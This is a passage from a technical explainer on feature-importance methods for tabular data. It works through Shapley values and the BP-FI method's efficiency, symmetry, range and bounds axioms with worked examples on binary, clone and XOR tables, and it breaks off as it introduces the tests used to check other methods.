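# Do feature-importance methods satisfy the efficiency, symmetry, range and bounds axioms on tabular data?

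## What is a feature-importance score, and why hold it to axioms?

A feature-importance score is a number that measures how much one column of a table matters for predicting another. In the bike-sharing dataset, for example, each of the 731 rows represents one day. Twelve of the columns, called features, hold facts such as the temperature, wind speed, season and day of the week. Another column, called the target, holds the number of bicycles people rented that day. A predictive model is a rule that predicts a row's target from its features, and training fits the rule to rows whose targets are already known.

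*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data scientist who trains a random forest on this table. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts rows by a chain of yes-or-no questions about their features. Her forest accounts for 90% of the variance in rentals on test data. To learn which features are associated with high or low rentals, she scores every feature by two standard methods. Both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began among the top six, but in different orders. She is therefore unsure which feature matters most and what the disagreement means.

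*The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) collects 196 basic feature-importance methods, and pairing some of them with different models and settings brings the total to 468. The paper gives two reasons for wanting such scores. Low scores point to columns that an analyst can drop, which may make a model faster and more accurate. High scores can point researchers to features worth studying, though a high score does not show that the feature causes the target.

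### How the common methods work

Random forests and other tree ensembles have a built-in feature-importance score called impurity importance. Each question in a tree splits a group of rows in two, and a good question leaves the target values less mixed within the two new groups than they were in the original group. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of these reductions in mixing over all the questions that use it.

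Permutation importance works on any trained model. Shuffle one column so that its values land in the wrong rows, run the model on the damaged table, and see how far its error rises. In symbols, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big],$$

where $Y$ is the target, $\hat f$ the model, $X$ the full set of features, $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled column, $X_{-j}$ the other features, and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A close relative, leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), retrains the model without the column instead of shuffling it. The data scientist with the bicycles used these two.

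Filters compute a statistic between a feature and the target directly from the table, without a model. The statistic might be a correlation coefficient or the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the target. Filters are fast, but most score one feature at a time, so they can miss features that are informative only in combination.

SHAP and LIME explain single predictions. LIME generates artificial rows close to the row being explained, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Its coefficients are the scores. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory explained in the second half of this section. Both methods' scores can be positive or negative, since a feature can push a prediction up or down.

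### Global or local, data or model

A global score measures a feature's importance across a whole dataset or model, while a local score measures it for one prediction. For example, a bank's model could have a single global score for the applicant's age and a different local score for age on every application. Analysts often average local scores to get global ones. For SHAP on tree models, they usually average the absolute values, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel.

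A feature-importance score can describe either the data or a model, and the difference is easy to overlook. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of a table that contains the same feature twice. A linear model fitted to this table by lasso regression makes the same predictions as one fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients in a different way. But the lasso model puts all the importance on one copy of the feature, while the ridge model divides it equally between the two. The two copies are equally important as facts about the world, but a score that rates them unequally for the lasso model may still describe that model accurately.

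The gap can be much wider. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which the target is pure noise, unrelated to $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The model predicts $X_1 - X_2$, so its output is always zero and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the two columns from cancelling and raises the error to 3, so permutation importance gives $X_1$ a score of 2. That score correctly reflects the model's dependence on $X_1$, but a scientist would be wrong to read it as evidence that $X_1$ carries information about the target.

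Harel and colleagues sort published methods by both distinctions. SHAP and LIME are local and describe a model. Some newer methods are global and describe data. They found no method for local scores about data, and they suspect the question itself is to blame: to say which characteristic of John Doe was responsible for his stroke is to estimate an individual causal effect, which is notoriously hard. Pries and colleagues test global scores only, but their 468 methods include some that describe data and some that describe models, so a failed test does not mean the same thing for all of them. (Their vocabulary needs care too. They use "model-agnostic" for methods that involve no model, where most of the field, Ewald and colleagues included, uses it for methods that work with any model.)

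### Why nobody can simply check the scores

An analyst can check a model's predictions against the recorded targets in held-out rows, but can't check importance scores this way because no table comes with a column of correct importances. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about explanations of single predictions. It also cites a count of how roughly 300 papers evaluated the new explanation methods they proposed. One in three offered only anecdotes, and one in seven ran a study with users.

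With artificial data, researchers can measure the error of an importance estimate, because each feature's true importance follows from the formula they chose to generate the target. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) reports such errors for LOCO on three standard test formulas with 20 features each. But these experiments only measure how well a method estimates its intended quantity. They don't establish whether that quantity should be called "importance", and methods differ in how they define importance.

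Feature-importance methods disagree a good deal. Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes under SHAP but in favour of it under Integrated Gradients, which follows the slope of the model's output. In *TraceSQL* (2026), a system for checking machine-written database queries, one feature ranks first by permutation importance, fourth by SHAP and lower still by the tree ensemble's built-in score. Pries and colleagues point to an earlier comparison in which one variable scored 3.19 by one measure and 0.265 by another. The measures share no scale, so a reader cannot tell from the two numbers whether they conflict.

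In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they met such disagreements in their day-to-day work. Some of the variation is noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two runs of LIME on the same data, differing only in their random seed, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.944, where 1 would mean the same order. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) notes that two methods can also agree and both misdescribe the model.

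Researchers have therefore tried stating in advance some properties, called axioms, that any acceptable score should have. Analysts can use axioms to identify a bad score without knowing the correct one. For example, if two columns are exact copies, a score meant to describe the data should not rate one above the other, however important they are. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually an ill-posed question. In their view, the answer depends on which axioms one prefers, and writing the axioms out at least makes that choice explicit. That seems right for methods that measure different things, but too generous to a method that is merely noisy or badly programmed.

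### From the worth of a set to the score of a feature

Most of the axioms in this field come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what it earns together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates the problem with a market in gloves. One player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless, so the problem is to decide how much of the dollar each player is due.

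A function $v$, called the characteristic function, describes such a game. It assigns each set $S$ of players a worth $v(S)$, which is what its members can obtain by themselves. For importance scores, the players are features, and $v(S)$ measures how well the features in $S$ together predict the target. For example, $v(S)$ might be the accuracy of a model trained on only those features. The empty set normally has worth 0.

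The glove market has an exact counterpart in tabular data. Let two features be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the target be their XOR, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Knowing one feature leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing both determines it completely. On a scale where 1 means full knowledge of the target, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$.

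Shapley's solution is to imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order and to give each the worth it adds on arrival, averaged over all orders. For $n$ features the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket on the right is what $i$ adds to the features already present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

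With two features there are two orders. If feature 1 comes first, it adds $0-0=0$. If it comes after feature 2, it adds $1-0=1$. Both fractions equal $\tfrac12$, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(1-0)=\tfrac12,$$

and by the same steps $\phi_2=\tfrac12$. Each glove owner gets fifty cents.

There are other ways to get from $v$ to a score. Harel and colleagues list four common rules, which give the following results on the coin-flip table.

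| Rule | Score of each feature | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the feature alone | 0 | 0 |
| Worth lost when the feature is removed from the full set | 1 | 2 |
| Largest worth the feature adds to any set | 1 | 2 |
| Average worth added over all orders (Shapley) | ½ | 1 |

Here the data are fully known and everyone agrees on $v$, yet the importance of a coin flip is 0, ½ or 1 depending on the rule. Any of these scores is reasonable for a feature that is useless alone but indispensable in combination with others. Pries and colleagues, who defend ½, concede that what counts as the correct score remains subjective.

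### Shapley's four axioms

Two modest demands settle the coin-flip case. Suppose the scores must add up to the worth of the full set, which is 1, and suppose features that play the same part must get the same score. Then each has to get ½. For larger tables these two demands leave room for many different scores, and two more close the gap. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the standard list:

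- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to the worth of the full set.
- Symmetry: identical players get equal scores.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each.

The first three axioms carry over easily to tabular data. For instance, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) interprets the null player as a feature that never improves a model's fit when added to the others. Additivity needs more explanation. Suppose an analyst scores the features of one classifier on two sets of rows, using total loss on the rows to measure worth. The axiom requires each feature's score on the pooled rows to equal the sum of its scores on the two sets.

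Shapley proved in 1953 that the averaging formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, explains that the original list had three axioms because it included the null-player condition in efficiency. Hart reports that Young later replaced additivity and the null-player condition with a single requirement, that a player's score depend only on what that player adds to each set. All these versions lead to the same rule, which is a large part of its appeal, although *Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether axioms written for players in a game suit the columns of a statistical model.

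The theorem takes $v$ as given, but for tabular data someone has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) catalogue the choices in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Some researchers retrain the model on every subset of features and use the goodness of fit as the worth. The original formulation of SHAP uses the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep their values from the row being explained. Others replace the absent features with values from a fixed reference row. Each choice yields its own unique Shapley value, and the results can differ sharply. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. The expected-output version still gave nonzero scores to the seven features the model did not use, because fixing the value of an unused feature changes which patients enter the average.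 The reference-row version gave those seven features scores of zero. Each version satisfies all four axioms for its own $v$.

The choice of $v$ also determines whether scores stay within limits. Shapley's axioms include efficiency and symmetry, but none of them keeps a score between 0 and 1, and with some worth functions a Shapley value is negative or in the hundreds. Pries and colleagues' method, BP-FI, uses a worth function that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the target depends on a set of features. The range and bounds axioms come from this choice.

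## What exactly do the four axioms require of a dataset?

Efficiency, symmetry and bounds all refer to the worth of sets of features, so checking them on a dataset requires first choosing how to measure that worth. BP-FI uses a measure that Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues designed for general use in statistics (*The BP Dependency Function*, 2022). This measure is the average change in the target's distribution after learning the features' values, divided by the largest change that any information could produce.

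The running example is a small table with three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, each an independent fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1. The target is the number these bits encode in binary, $Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + 4X_3$, so it takes each value from 0 to 7 with probability 1/8. Pries and colleagues use this as their first test dataset, with 125 rows for each of the eight combinations of feature values.

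### How far a feature shifts the target

Berkelmans and colleagues start from the expected absolute change in distribution, UD. For discrete variables it is

$$\mathrm{UD}(X,Y)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y \big|\,p(y\mid x)-p(y)\,\big|,$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of all rows with target value $y$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the share among only those rows where the feature equals $x$. The inner sum compares the target's distribution before and after one learns that the feature equals $x$. The outer sum averages this over the feature's values. $X$ can also stand for several features at once, in which case $x$ is a combination of values.

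If we learn that $X_1=0$, then $Y$ must be even. The probability of each of the four even numbers rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the probability of each of the four odd numbers falls from 1/8 to 0. These eight changes of 1/8 add up to 1. The total is the same if we learn that $X_1=1$, so $\mathrm{UD}(X_1,Y)=1$. The total is 1 although only half of the probability moves, because UD includes both the decreases and the increases.

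The size of UD depends on the target as well as on the feature, so it needs a maximum to compare with. Perfect information about $Y$ moves one value from $p(y)$ to 1 and all the others to 0, a total change of $2(1-p(y))$. Averaging over the values of $Y$ gives

$$\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)=2\Big(1-\sum_y p(y)^2\Big),$$

which is $2(1-\tfrac18)=\tfrac74$ for the three bits.

No feature can exceed this. To see why, fix one target value $y$ and let $q$ be the probability that the feature takes a value which makes $y$ at least as likely as before. The increases and decreases for $y$ cancel out on average, so the total change for $y$ is twice the total increase. The feature can take one of those favourable values together with $Y=y$ no more often than either event happens alone, so the total change is at most

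$$2\big(\min(q,p(y))-q\,p(y)\big)\le 2\,p(y)\,(1-p(y)).$$

Adding this up over all $y$ gives $\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)$. In the discrete case a feature reaches the maximum only if it determines $Y$.

The Berkelmans-Pries dependency of $Y$ on $X$ is the ratio

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X)=\frac{\mathrm{UD}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)}.$$

In the example it depends only on how many of the bits one knows.

| Bits known | Values $Y$ can still take | UD | Dep |
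|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/4 | 1 |

Dep is 0 exactly when the target is independent of the feature, and 1 when the feature determines the target. Swapping the two variables can change its value. $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_1)$ is 4/7, but $\mathrm{Dep}(X_1\mid Y)$ is 1, because $X_1$ is the first bit of $Y$ and so $Y$ determines it. If the target has the same value in every row, the ratio is 0/0 and Dep is undefined.

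Dep gives one bit out of three a score of 4/7, while a rival measure, the uncertainty coefficient, gives it 1/3. The uncertainty coefficient is the mutual information between feature and target divided by the target's entropy. Berkelmans and colleagues checked 13 existing measures against their own list of eight requirements and found that this one came closest to meeting them all. It fails a requirement about random choices between independent variables. Suppose a referee flips two fair coins, picks one at random and announces how it landed, but not which coin it was. Berkelmans and colleagues hold that the first coin's dependency on the announcement should equal the probability that the referee picked it, which is ½. Dep gives exactly ½, while the uncertainty coefficient gives about 0.19. Each measure gives the tidier answer in one of the two examples, and I see no neutral way to choose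 between them, although the exact scores below depend on the choice.

### BP-FI on three bits and a copy

BP-FI defines the importance of feature $i$ as its Shapley value, $\mathrm{FI}(i)=\phi_i(v)$, where the worth of a feature set $S$ is the dependency of $Y$ on $S$, $v(S)=\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S)$. If features are added one at a time, a feature's score is the increase in dependency when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

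With three bits, each one comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. It adds 4/7, 2/7 or 1/7 accordingly, so its score is

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac47+\tfrac27+\tfrac17\right)=\tfrac13 .$$

Now add a fourth column, $C$, which is a clone of $X_1$: an exact copy. There are 24 orders of four features. In 12 of them $C$ comes before $X_1$, and $X_1$ then adds nothing. The other 12 divide as follows. In 6 orders $X_1$ comes first and adds 4/7. In 4 orders it follows exactly one of the other bits and adds 2/7. In 2 orders it follows both other bits and adds 1/7. Therefore

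$$\mathrm{FI}(X_1)=\frac{1}{24}\left(6\cdot\tfrac47+4\cdot\tfrac27+2\cdot\tfrac17\right)=\frac{17}{84}\approx 0.202,$$

and the same count gives $C$ the same score.

$X_2$ has no copy, so it adds something in every order. It comes first in 6 orders and adds 4/7. In 8 orders the columns ahead of it reveal just one bit, and it adds 2/7. These are the 6 orders with one column ahead, plus the 2 in which $C$ and $X_1$ are both ahead and duplicate each other. In the remaining 10 orders the other two bits are already present and it adds 1/7. So

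$$\mathrm{FI}(X_2)=\frac{1}{24}\left(6\cdot\tfrac47+8\cdot\tfrac27+10\cdot\tfrac17\right)=\frac{25}{84}\approx 0.298,$$

and $X_3$ gets the same. These are the values that Pries and colleagues report for this dataset: 0.202, 0.202, 0.298 and 0.298.

The clone has cut the score of $X_1$ from 0.333 to 0.202. Pries and colleagues prove that under BP-FI a clone can never raise the original's score. Any set that already includes the clone now contributes nothing. Any set without it contributes the same gain as before but with a smaller weight, by a factor of $(n-|S|)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of features before cloning. (Their preprint adds that the score falls when the feature is null-independent, meaning that it adds no dependency to any set. That is a slip, since such a feature scores 0 with or without a clone. Pries's dissertation, *Fundamentals of Data Science*, corrects it to features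 that are *not* null-independent.)

Together, however, the two copies score 0.405, more than the 0.333 that $X_1$ scored alone. Two copies have more chances to come early in the order, and Dep gives the most credit to the first bit added. Under the uncertainty coefficient, each new bit would add 1/3 regardless of its position, so the copies would get 1/6 each and the other two bits would each keep 1/3.

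### Efficiency and symmetry come from the Shapley formula

The four axioms are theorems for BP-FI. Pries and colleagues also apply them as requirements to other methods, replacing FI in the formulas below with each method's scores.

Efficiency requires that

$$\sum_{i\in N}\mathrm{FI}(i)=\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N).$$

The proof adds up what each feature contributes when the features arrive in any single order. Each contribution is the worth after a feature arrives minus the worth before it, so the intermediate worths cancel and the sum is $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)-\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid\varnothing)$. Every order gives this total, so the average over all orders does too. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) states the axiom in this general form, with the worth of the empty set subtracted. For Dep that worth is 0, because conditioning on no features leaves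 the target's distribution unchanged. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) calls this condition zero-normalization.

On the table with the clone, the exact scores add up to $(17+17+25+25)/84=1$, which is the dependency of $Y$ on all four columns. The total was also 1 before the clone was added. Efficiency implies that adding a column with no new information leaves the total unchanged, though the individual scores may change.

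The right-hand side is specific to BP-FI. The scores of a Shapley method with a different worth function can add up to something else.

Symmetry requires that

$$\text{if }\ \mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{i\})=\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{j\})\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\},\ \text{ then }\ \mathrm{FI}(i)=\mathrm{FI}(j).$$

The proof pairs each order with the one obtained by swapping $i$ and $j$. Suppose $i$ comes before $j$ in the original order, and let $S$ be the features ahead of $i$. Then $i$ adds $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S)$. In the swapped order, $j$ comes after the same $S$ and, by assumption, adds the same amount. If $j$ comes before $i$ in the original order, let $S$ be the features ahead of $i$ other than $j$. Then $i$ raises the worth from $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{j\})$ to $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{i,j\})$, while in the swapped order $j$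 raises it from $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{i\})$ to the same level. The starting points are equal by assumption, so the gains are equal. Since all orders carry the same weight, $i$ and $j$ have the same average gain.

In the example, $C$ and $X_1$ are interchangeable and both score 0.202, while $X_2$ and $X_3$ are interchangeable and both score 0.298. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a dependency of 4/7 alone, but they are not interchangeable, because adding $X_1$ to $\{C\}$ leaves the dependency at 4/7 and adding $X_2$ raises it to 6/7. Symmetry applies only when two features match in every context, not just in their correlation with the target, so it puts no condition on how the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ compare.

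The proofs of efficiency and symmetry use only the fact that Dep is 0 for the empty set, so both axioms would hold for the Shapley value of any other worth function with this property.

### Range and bounds need a worth that never falls

Not every Shapley value satisfies the range and bounds axioms. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), for example, measures worth by squared error. With such a worth function, scores for the bicycle table would be in units of squared bicycles and could be far above 1.

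What BP-FI has in addition is that extra features never lower Dep:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S)\le \mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid S\cup\{i\}).$$

Berkelmans and colleagues prove a more general result, that replacing $X$ by any function of $X$ never raises the dependency of $Y$ on it. Dropping a column is one such function. For discrete variables there is also a direct argument. Let $s$ be a combination of values of the features in $S$, and $t$ a value of feature $i$. The distribution of $Y$ given $s$ is an average of its distributions given both $s$ and $t$:

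$$p(y\mid s)=\sum_t p(t\mid s)\,p(y\mid s,t).$$

The distance of an average from $p(y)$ is at most the average of the distances, so

$$\big|p(y\mid s)-p(y)\big|\le\sum_t p(t\mid s)\,\big|p(y\mid s,t)-p(y)\big|.$$

Multiplying by $p(s)$ and summing over $s$ and $y$ gives $\mathrm{UD}(S,Y)\le\mathrm{UD}(S\cup\{i\},Y)$. Dividing both sides by $\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)$ finishes the proof. Some other measures of worth, such as the test accuracy of a retrained model, can fall when an analyst adds a useless column.

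Range requires that

$$0\le \mathrm{FI}(i)\le 1 .$$

With Dep as the worth, every bracket in the Shapley formula is the change in Dep from adding a feature, which is at least 0. Each score is a sum of these changes with positive weights, so it is also at least 0. Efficiency makes the scores add up to $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$, which is at most 1, and since no score is negative, none can be above 1. Pries and colleagues defend the axiom because nobody can interpret a score of 4.2 without knowing how high or low the scores can go.

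Bounds requires that

$$\frac{\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)}{n}\le \mathrm{FI}(i)\le \mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N).$$

The upper bound follows in the same way as the upper limit of the range. The scores add up to $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$ and none is negative, so none can exceed the sum. The lower bound is the empty-set term of the Shapley sum. Its weight is $0!\,(n-1)!/n!=1/n$, the share of orders in which feature $i$ comes first, and the bracketed difference is $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)-0$. The other terms are at least 0, so dropping them cannot increase the sum.

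In the table with the clone, each of the four columns has a dependency of 4/7 by itself, so the lower bound is $(4/7)/4 = 1/7\approx0.143$. The upper bound is 1. Both 0.202 and 0.298 lie between these bounds, and therefore also within the range.

A feature's BP-FI score can be lower than its own dependency $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)$. Each of the three original bits, for example, has a dependency of 4/7 and a score of only 1/3. BP-FI therefore violates the condition game theorists call individual rationality, that no player should receive less than that player could get alone. Pries and colleagues reply that a human player could refuse to cooperate on such terms, but a feature has no free will. The divisor $n$ in the lower bound cannot be smaller, because if a table has three features and each determines the target, all three have a dependency of 1 and a score of exactly 1/3, which is the lower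 bound. The upper bound is also attainable, since a feature that determines the target scores 1 when the others are null-independent and score 0.

### How the axioms depend on one another

Any set of scores that satisfies bounds also satisfies range, because Dep lies between 0 and 1. The converse is false. If all the features together have a dependency of 0.3, a score of 0.9 satisfies range but violates bounds. For any method, including BP-FI, efficiency and non-negative scores together imply the upper bound but not the lower one.

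The table below applies the axioms to six possible sets of scores for $C$, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, in that order.

| Scores | Efficiency | Symmetry | Range | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.202, 0.202, 0.298, 0.298 (BP-FI) | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.571, 0.571, 0.571, 0.571 | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | holds | fails | holds | fails |
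| −0.1, −0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 20.2, 20.2, 29.8, 29.8 | fails | holds | fails | fails |

A filter that scored each feature by its own dependency of 4/7 would produce the scores of 0.571. They add up to 2.29 because the filter counts the information that columns share in full for each column. A lasso model might produce the row that starts with 0, giving all the credit for the first bit to one of its two copies. The zero violates symmetry, and it also violates the lower bound because $C$ by itself is quite informative about the target. The last row is BP-FI in percentages. It ranks the features exactly as BP-FI does but fails three of the four axioms, so a method that fails an axiom has not necessarily misjudged which features matter.

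The row of equal quarters is more troubling because it satisfies all four axioms yet gives a column with a copy the same score as a column without one. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable features, but it also allows them for other features. On this table, the axioms allow each copy any score from 0.143 to 0.357, as long as the other two bits share the remainder equally. The uncertainty coefficient's scores of 1/6 and 1/3 are also allowed. The four axioms can therefore expose some bad scores, but they do not single out BP-FI's. They do on the original table, without the clone, because all three bits are interchangeable and efficiency then forces each score to be 1/3.

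### Where the lower bound is empty

In the XOR table of two coin flips, each feature alone has $\mathrm{Dep}=0$ and the two together have $\mathrm{Dep}=1$. The lower bound on each score is $0/2=0$, which range already requires. BP-FI gives each feature ½, but a method that gives both features 0 would also satisfy symmetry, range and bounds. Only efficiency rules it out, because it requires the scores to add up to 1.

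This is also why an independent feature need not be null-independent. Each coin flip is independent of the XOR, yet it adds a full unit of dependency once the other flip is present. The converse does hold, because the lower bound implies that a feature with a BP-FI score of 0 has $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)=0$ and is therefore independent of the target.

The bound is empty here because it keeps one term of the Shapley sum and discards the rest. With two or more features, one can also keep the last term, for the orders in which feature $i$ arrives after all the others. This gives a stronger bound:

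$$\mathrm{FI}(i)\ge\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)+\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)-\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N\setminus\{i\})\Big).$$

For the XOR table, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12(0+1-0)=\tfrac12$, exactly the BP-FI score. But cloning a feature makes this bound uninformative too. If we add a copy of $X_1$ to the table, removing either copy loses no information while the other remains, so both copies have a lower bound of 0 again.

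Their BP-FI scores are not 0. $X_1$ adds something only if $X_2$ is already present and the clone is not, which happens in one of the six orders, so each copy scores 1/6. $X_2$ adds 1 unless it comes first, so it scores 2/3. Pries and colleagues report the same values of 0.167, 0.167 and 0.667. They list the feature values as 1 and 2 in their appendix, but with those values their formula for the target is not an XOR. The reported scores match 0 and 1. In this table the copies together score 1/3, less than the 1/2 that $X_1$ scored before it was cloned, whereas cloning a bit in the binary table raised the joint score. Under XOR, a copy that comes first adds nothing, and having two copies makes it more likely that $X_2$ comes after at least one of them and adds the whole dependency.

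## How is an axiom turned into a test that a method can fail?

An axiom such as symmetry is a claim about every possible table, so only a proof can establish that a method satisfies it. Pries and colleagues have such proofs for BP-FI. They judged proofs infeasible for the rest of their collection, since 18 requirements and 468 methods would require more than 8,000 of them, so they looked for counterexamples instead. Each of their 18 tests runs a method on small artificial tables and checks whether the scores break one requirement.

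If a method's scores break the requirement on even one table, the method does not satisfy it. A pass means only that the tested tables contain no counterexample. For example, the filter that scores each feature by its own dependency, $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)$, satisfies efficiency on any table with a single feature, because that one score is also the total. On the table of three bits, its scores add up to $3\times\tfrac47\approx1.71$ instead of 1. Whether the filter passes therefore depends on whether the test includes a table with several overlapping features.

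### The 468 methods

Pries and colleagues included every method that they found code for in R or Python, or could easily code themselves. They count 196 base methods, but their published list has 202 numbered entries, the last of which is BP-FI itself. They ran ten entries, including permutation importance and five algorithms for computing SHAP scores, with 19 models each. They ran four more, from the SAGE package for global Shapley scores, with 17 each. These 14 entries account for 258 of the 468 methods, so a few ideas weigh heavily in any count over the whole collection. For instance, a flaw in permutation importance could show up as 19 failures.

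Every method ran with its package's default settings, so a method that failed a test might have passed with different settings.

The study covers only classification, where the target is a label rather than a quantity. To compute Dep with a continuous target, an analyst must first sort the values into bins, and the choice of bins can change the scores considerably. Pries and colleagues wanted to avoid blaming a method for the effects of binning. Some of the 19 models, such as linear and lasso regression, still treat the labels as quantities because they predict numbers.

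### Six families of tables

The 28 tables have between one and six features each.

| Family | Tables | Target | Variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary system | 5 | The number that three bits encode | A clone of one bit; extra columns $Y^2$ and $Y^3$; a different column order |
| Null-independent | 2 | A coin flip unrelated to the three features | An extra column that never changes |
| Increasing bins | 3 | One of 1,000 equally spaced values from 0 to 1 | Features that round the target down to grids of 10 to 1,000 values; a clone |
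| Dependent | 3 | A copy of the first feature | The other two features are unrelated to the target, or equal $Y^2$ and $Y^3$ |
| XOR | 4 | The XOR of two coin flips | One flip missing from the table; a clone; an unrelated third feature |
| Probability | 11 | A bit taken from one of two features, chosen at random | The chance $p$ of choosing the first feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |

The columns $Y^2$ and $Y^3$ are fully informative features because each of these targets can be recovered from its square or cube. Adding $Y^2$ to the binary table with the clone changes the BP-FI scores to 0.148 for each copy of the first bit, 0.183 for each of the other bits and 0.338 for $Y^2$. Although $Y^2$ determines the target by itself, it gets only about a third of the credit because the bits together also determine the target.

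The probability tables need more explanation. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent, each 0 or 2 with equal probability, and let a selector $S$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 2 otherwise. The table shows neither the $Z$s nor the selector. Its columns are

$$X_i=Z_i+(S-1),\qquad Y=\lfloor X_S/2\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the selector is 1, both features are even, and the target is half of $X_1$. If it is 2, both are odd, and the target depends only on $X_2$. Anyone who sees an even $X_1$ therefore knows the target, while an odd $X_1$ gives no information about it. This makes $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_1)=p$ and $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_2)=1-p$, and the two features together determine the target, so

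$$\mathrm{FI}(X_1)=\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\big(1-(1-p)\big)=p .$$

Pries and colleagues call this outcome natural, since $X_1$ determines the target with probability $p$ and otherwise gives no information about it. The argument does not rely on their choice of dependency measure, because the uncertainty coefficient gives each feature the same values as their measure does here.

These formulas come from the body of the paper, and the reported BP-FI scores fit them. As with the XOR tables, the appendix gives a different coding, under which the target would take three values instead of two. *Fundamentals of Data Science* reprints both codings uncorrected.

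### Why the tables contain no sampling noise

Pries and colleagues generated their rows with what they call a fixed draw, in which each combination of values occurs exactly as often as its probability dictates. They also show a random draw of the binary table, in which the counts of the eight combinations range from 109 to 136 instead of all being 125. No two bits are exactly interchangeable in such a sample, so a method could give them slightly different scores and still be correct for that data.

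Sampling error affects the test of independence more than the test of symmetry. Suppose a researcher draws 2,000 random rows with three coin-flip features and an unrelated coin-flip target. Each of the eight feature combinations has about 250 rows, and the share of ones among their targets typically differs from one half by two or three percentage points. These differences add up to a measured dependency of roughly 0.05 on all three features together, although the true value is 0. BP-FI would divide that 0.05 among the three unrelated features.

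With a fixed draw, the target is 1 in exactly half of the rows of every group, so the dependency is exactly 0. This balance also requires the null-independent tables to have 2,000 rows instead of the 1,000 used in the others, because three features and a target make 16 combinations, and 2,000 divides evenly by 16 but 1,000 does not.

Pries and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem. Let five features and a target each take one of ten values at random. There are 100,000 combinations of feature values, so in a table with far fewer rows almost every combination occurs only once. The five values together then identify the row and therefore its target. The scores should add up to 1 for that table, although the features are useless for predicting the target in a new row. A fixed draw makes the table match the process behind it exactly, which keeps sampling error out of the tests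 but also makes the table unlike any an analyst will meet in practice.

### Seven tests for four axioms

All seven tests begin by running the method on a table and recording one score for each feature. They continue as follows.

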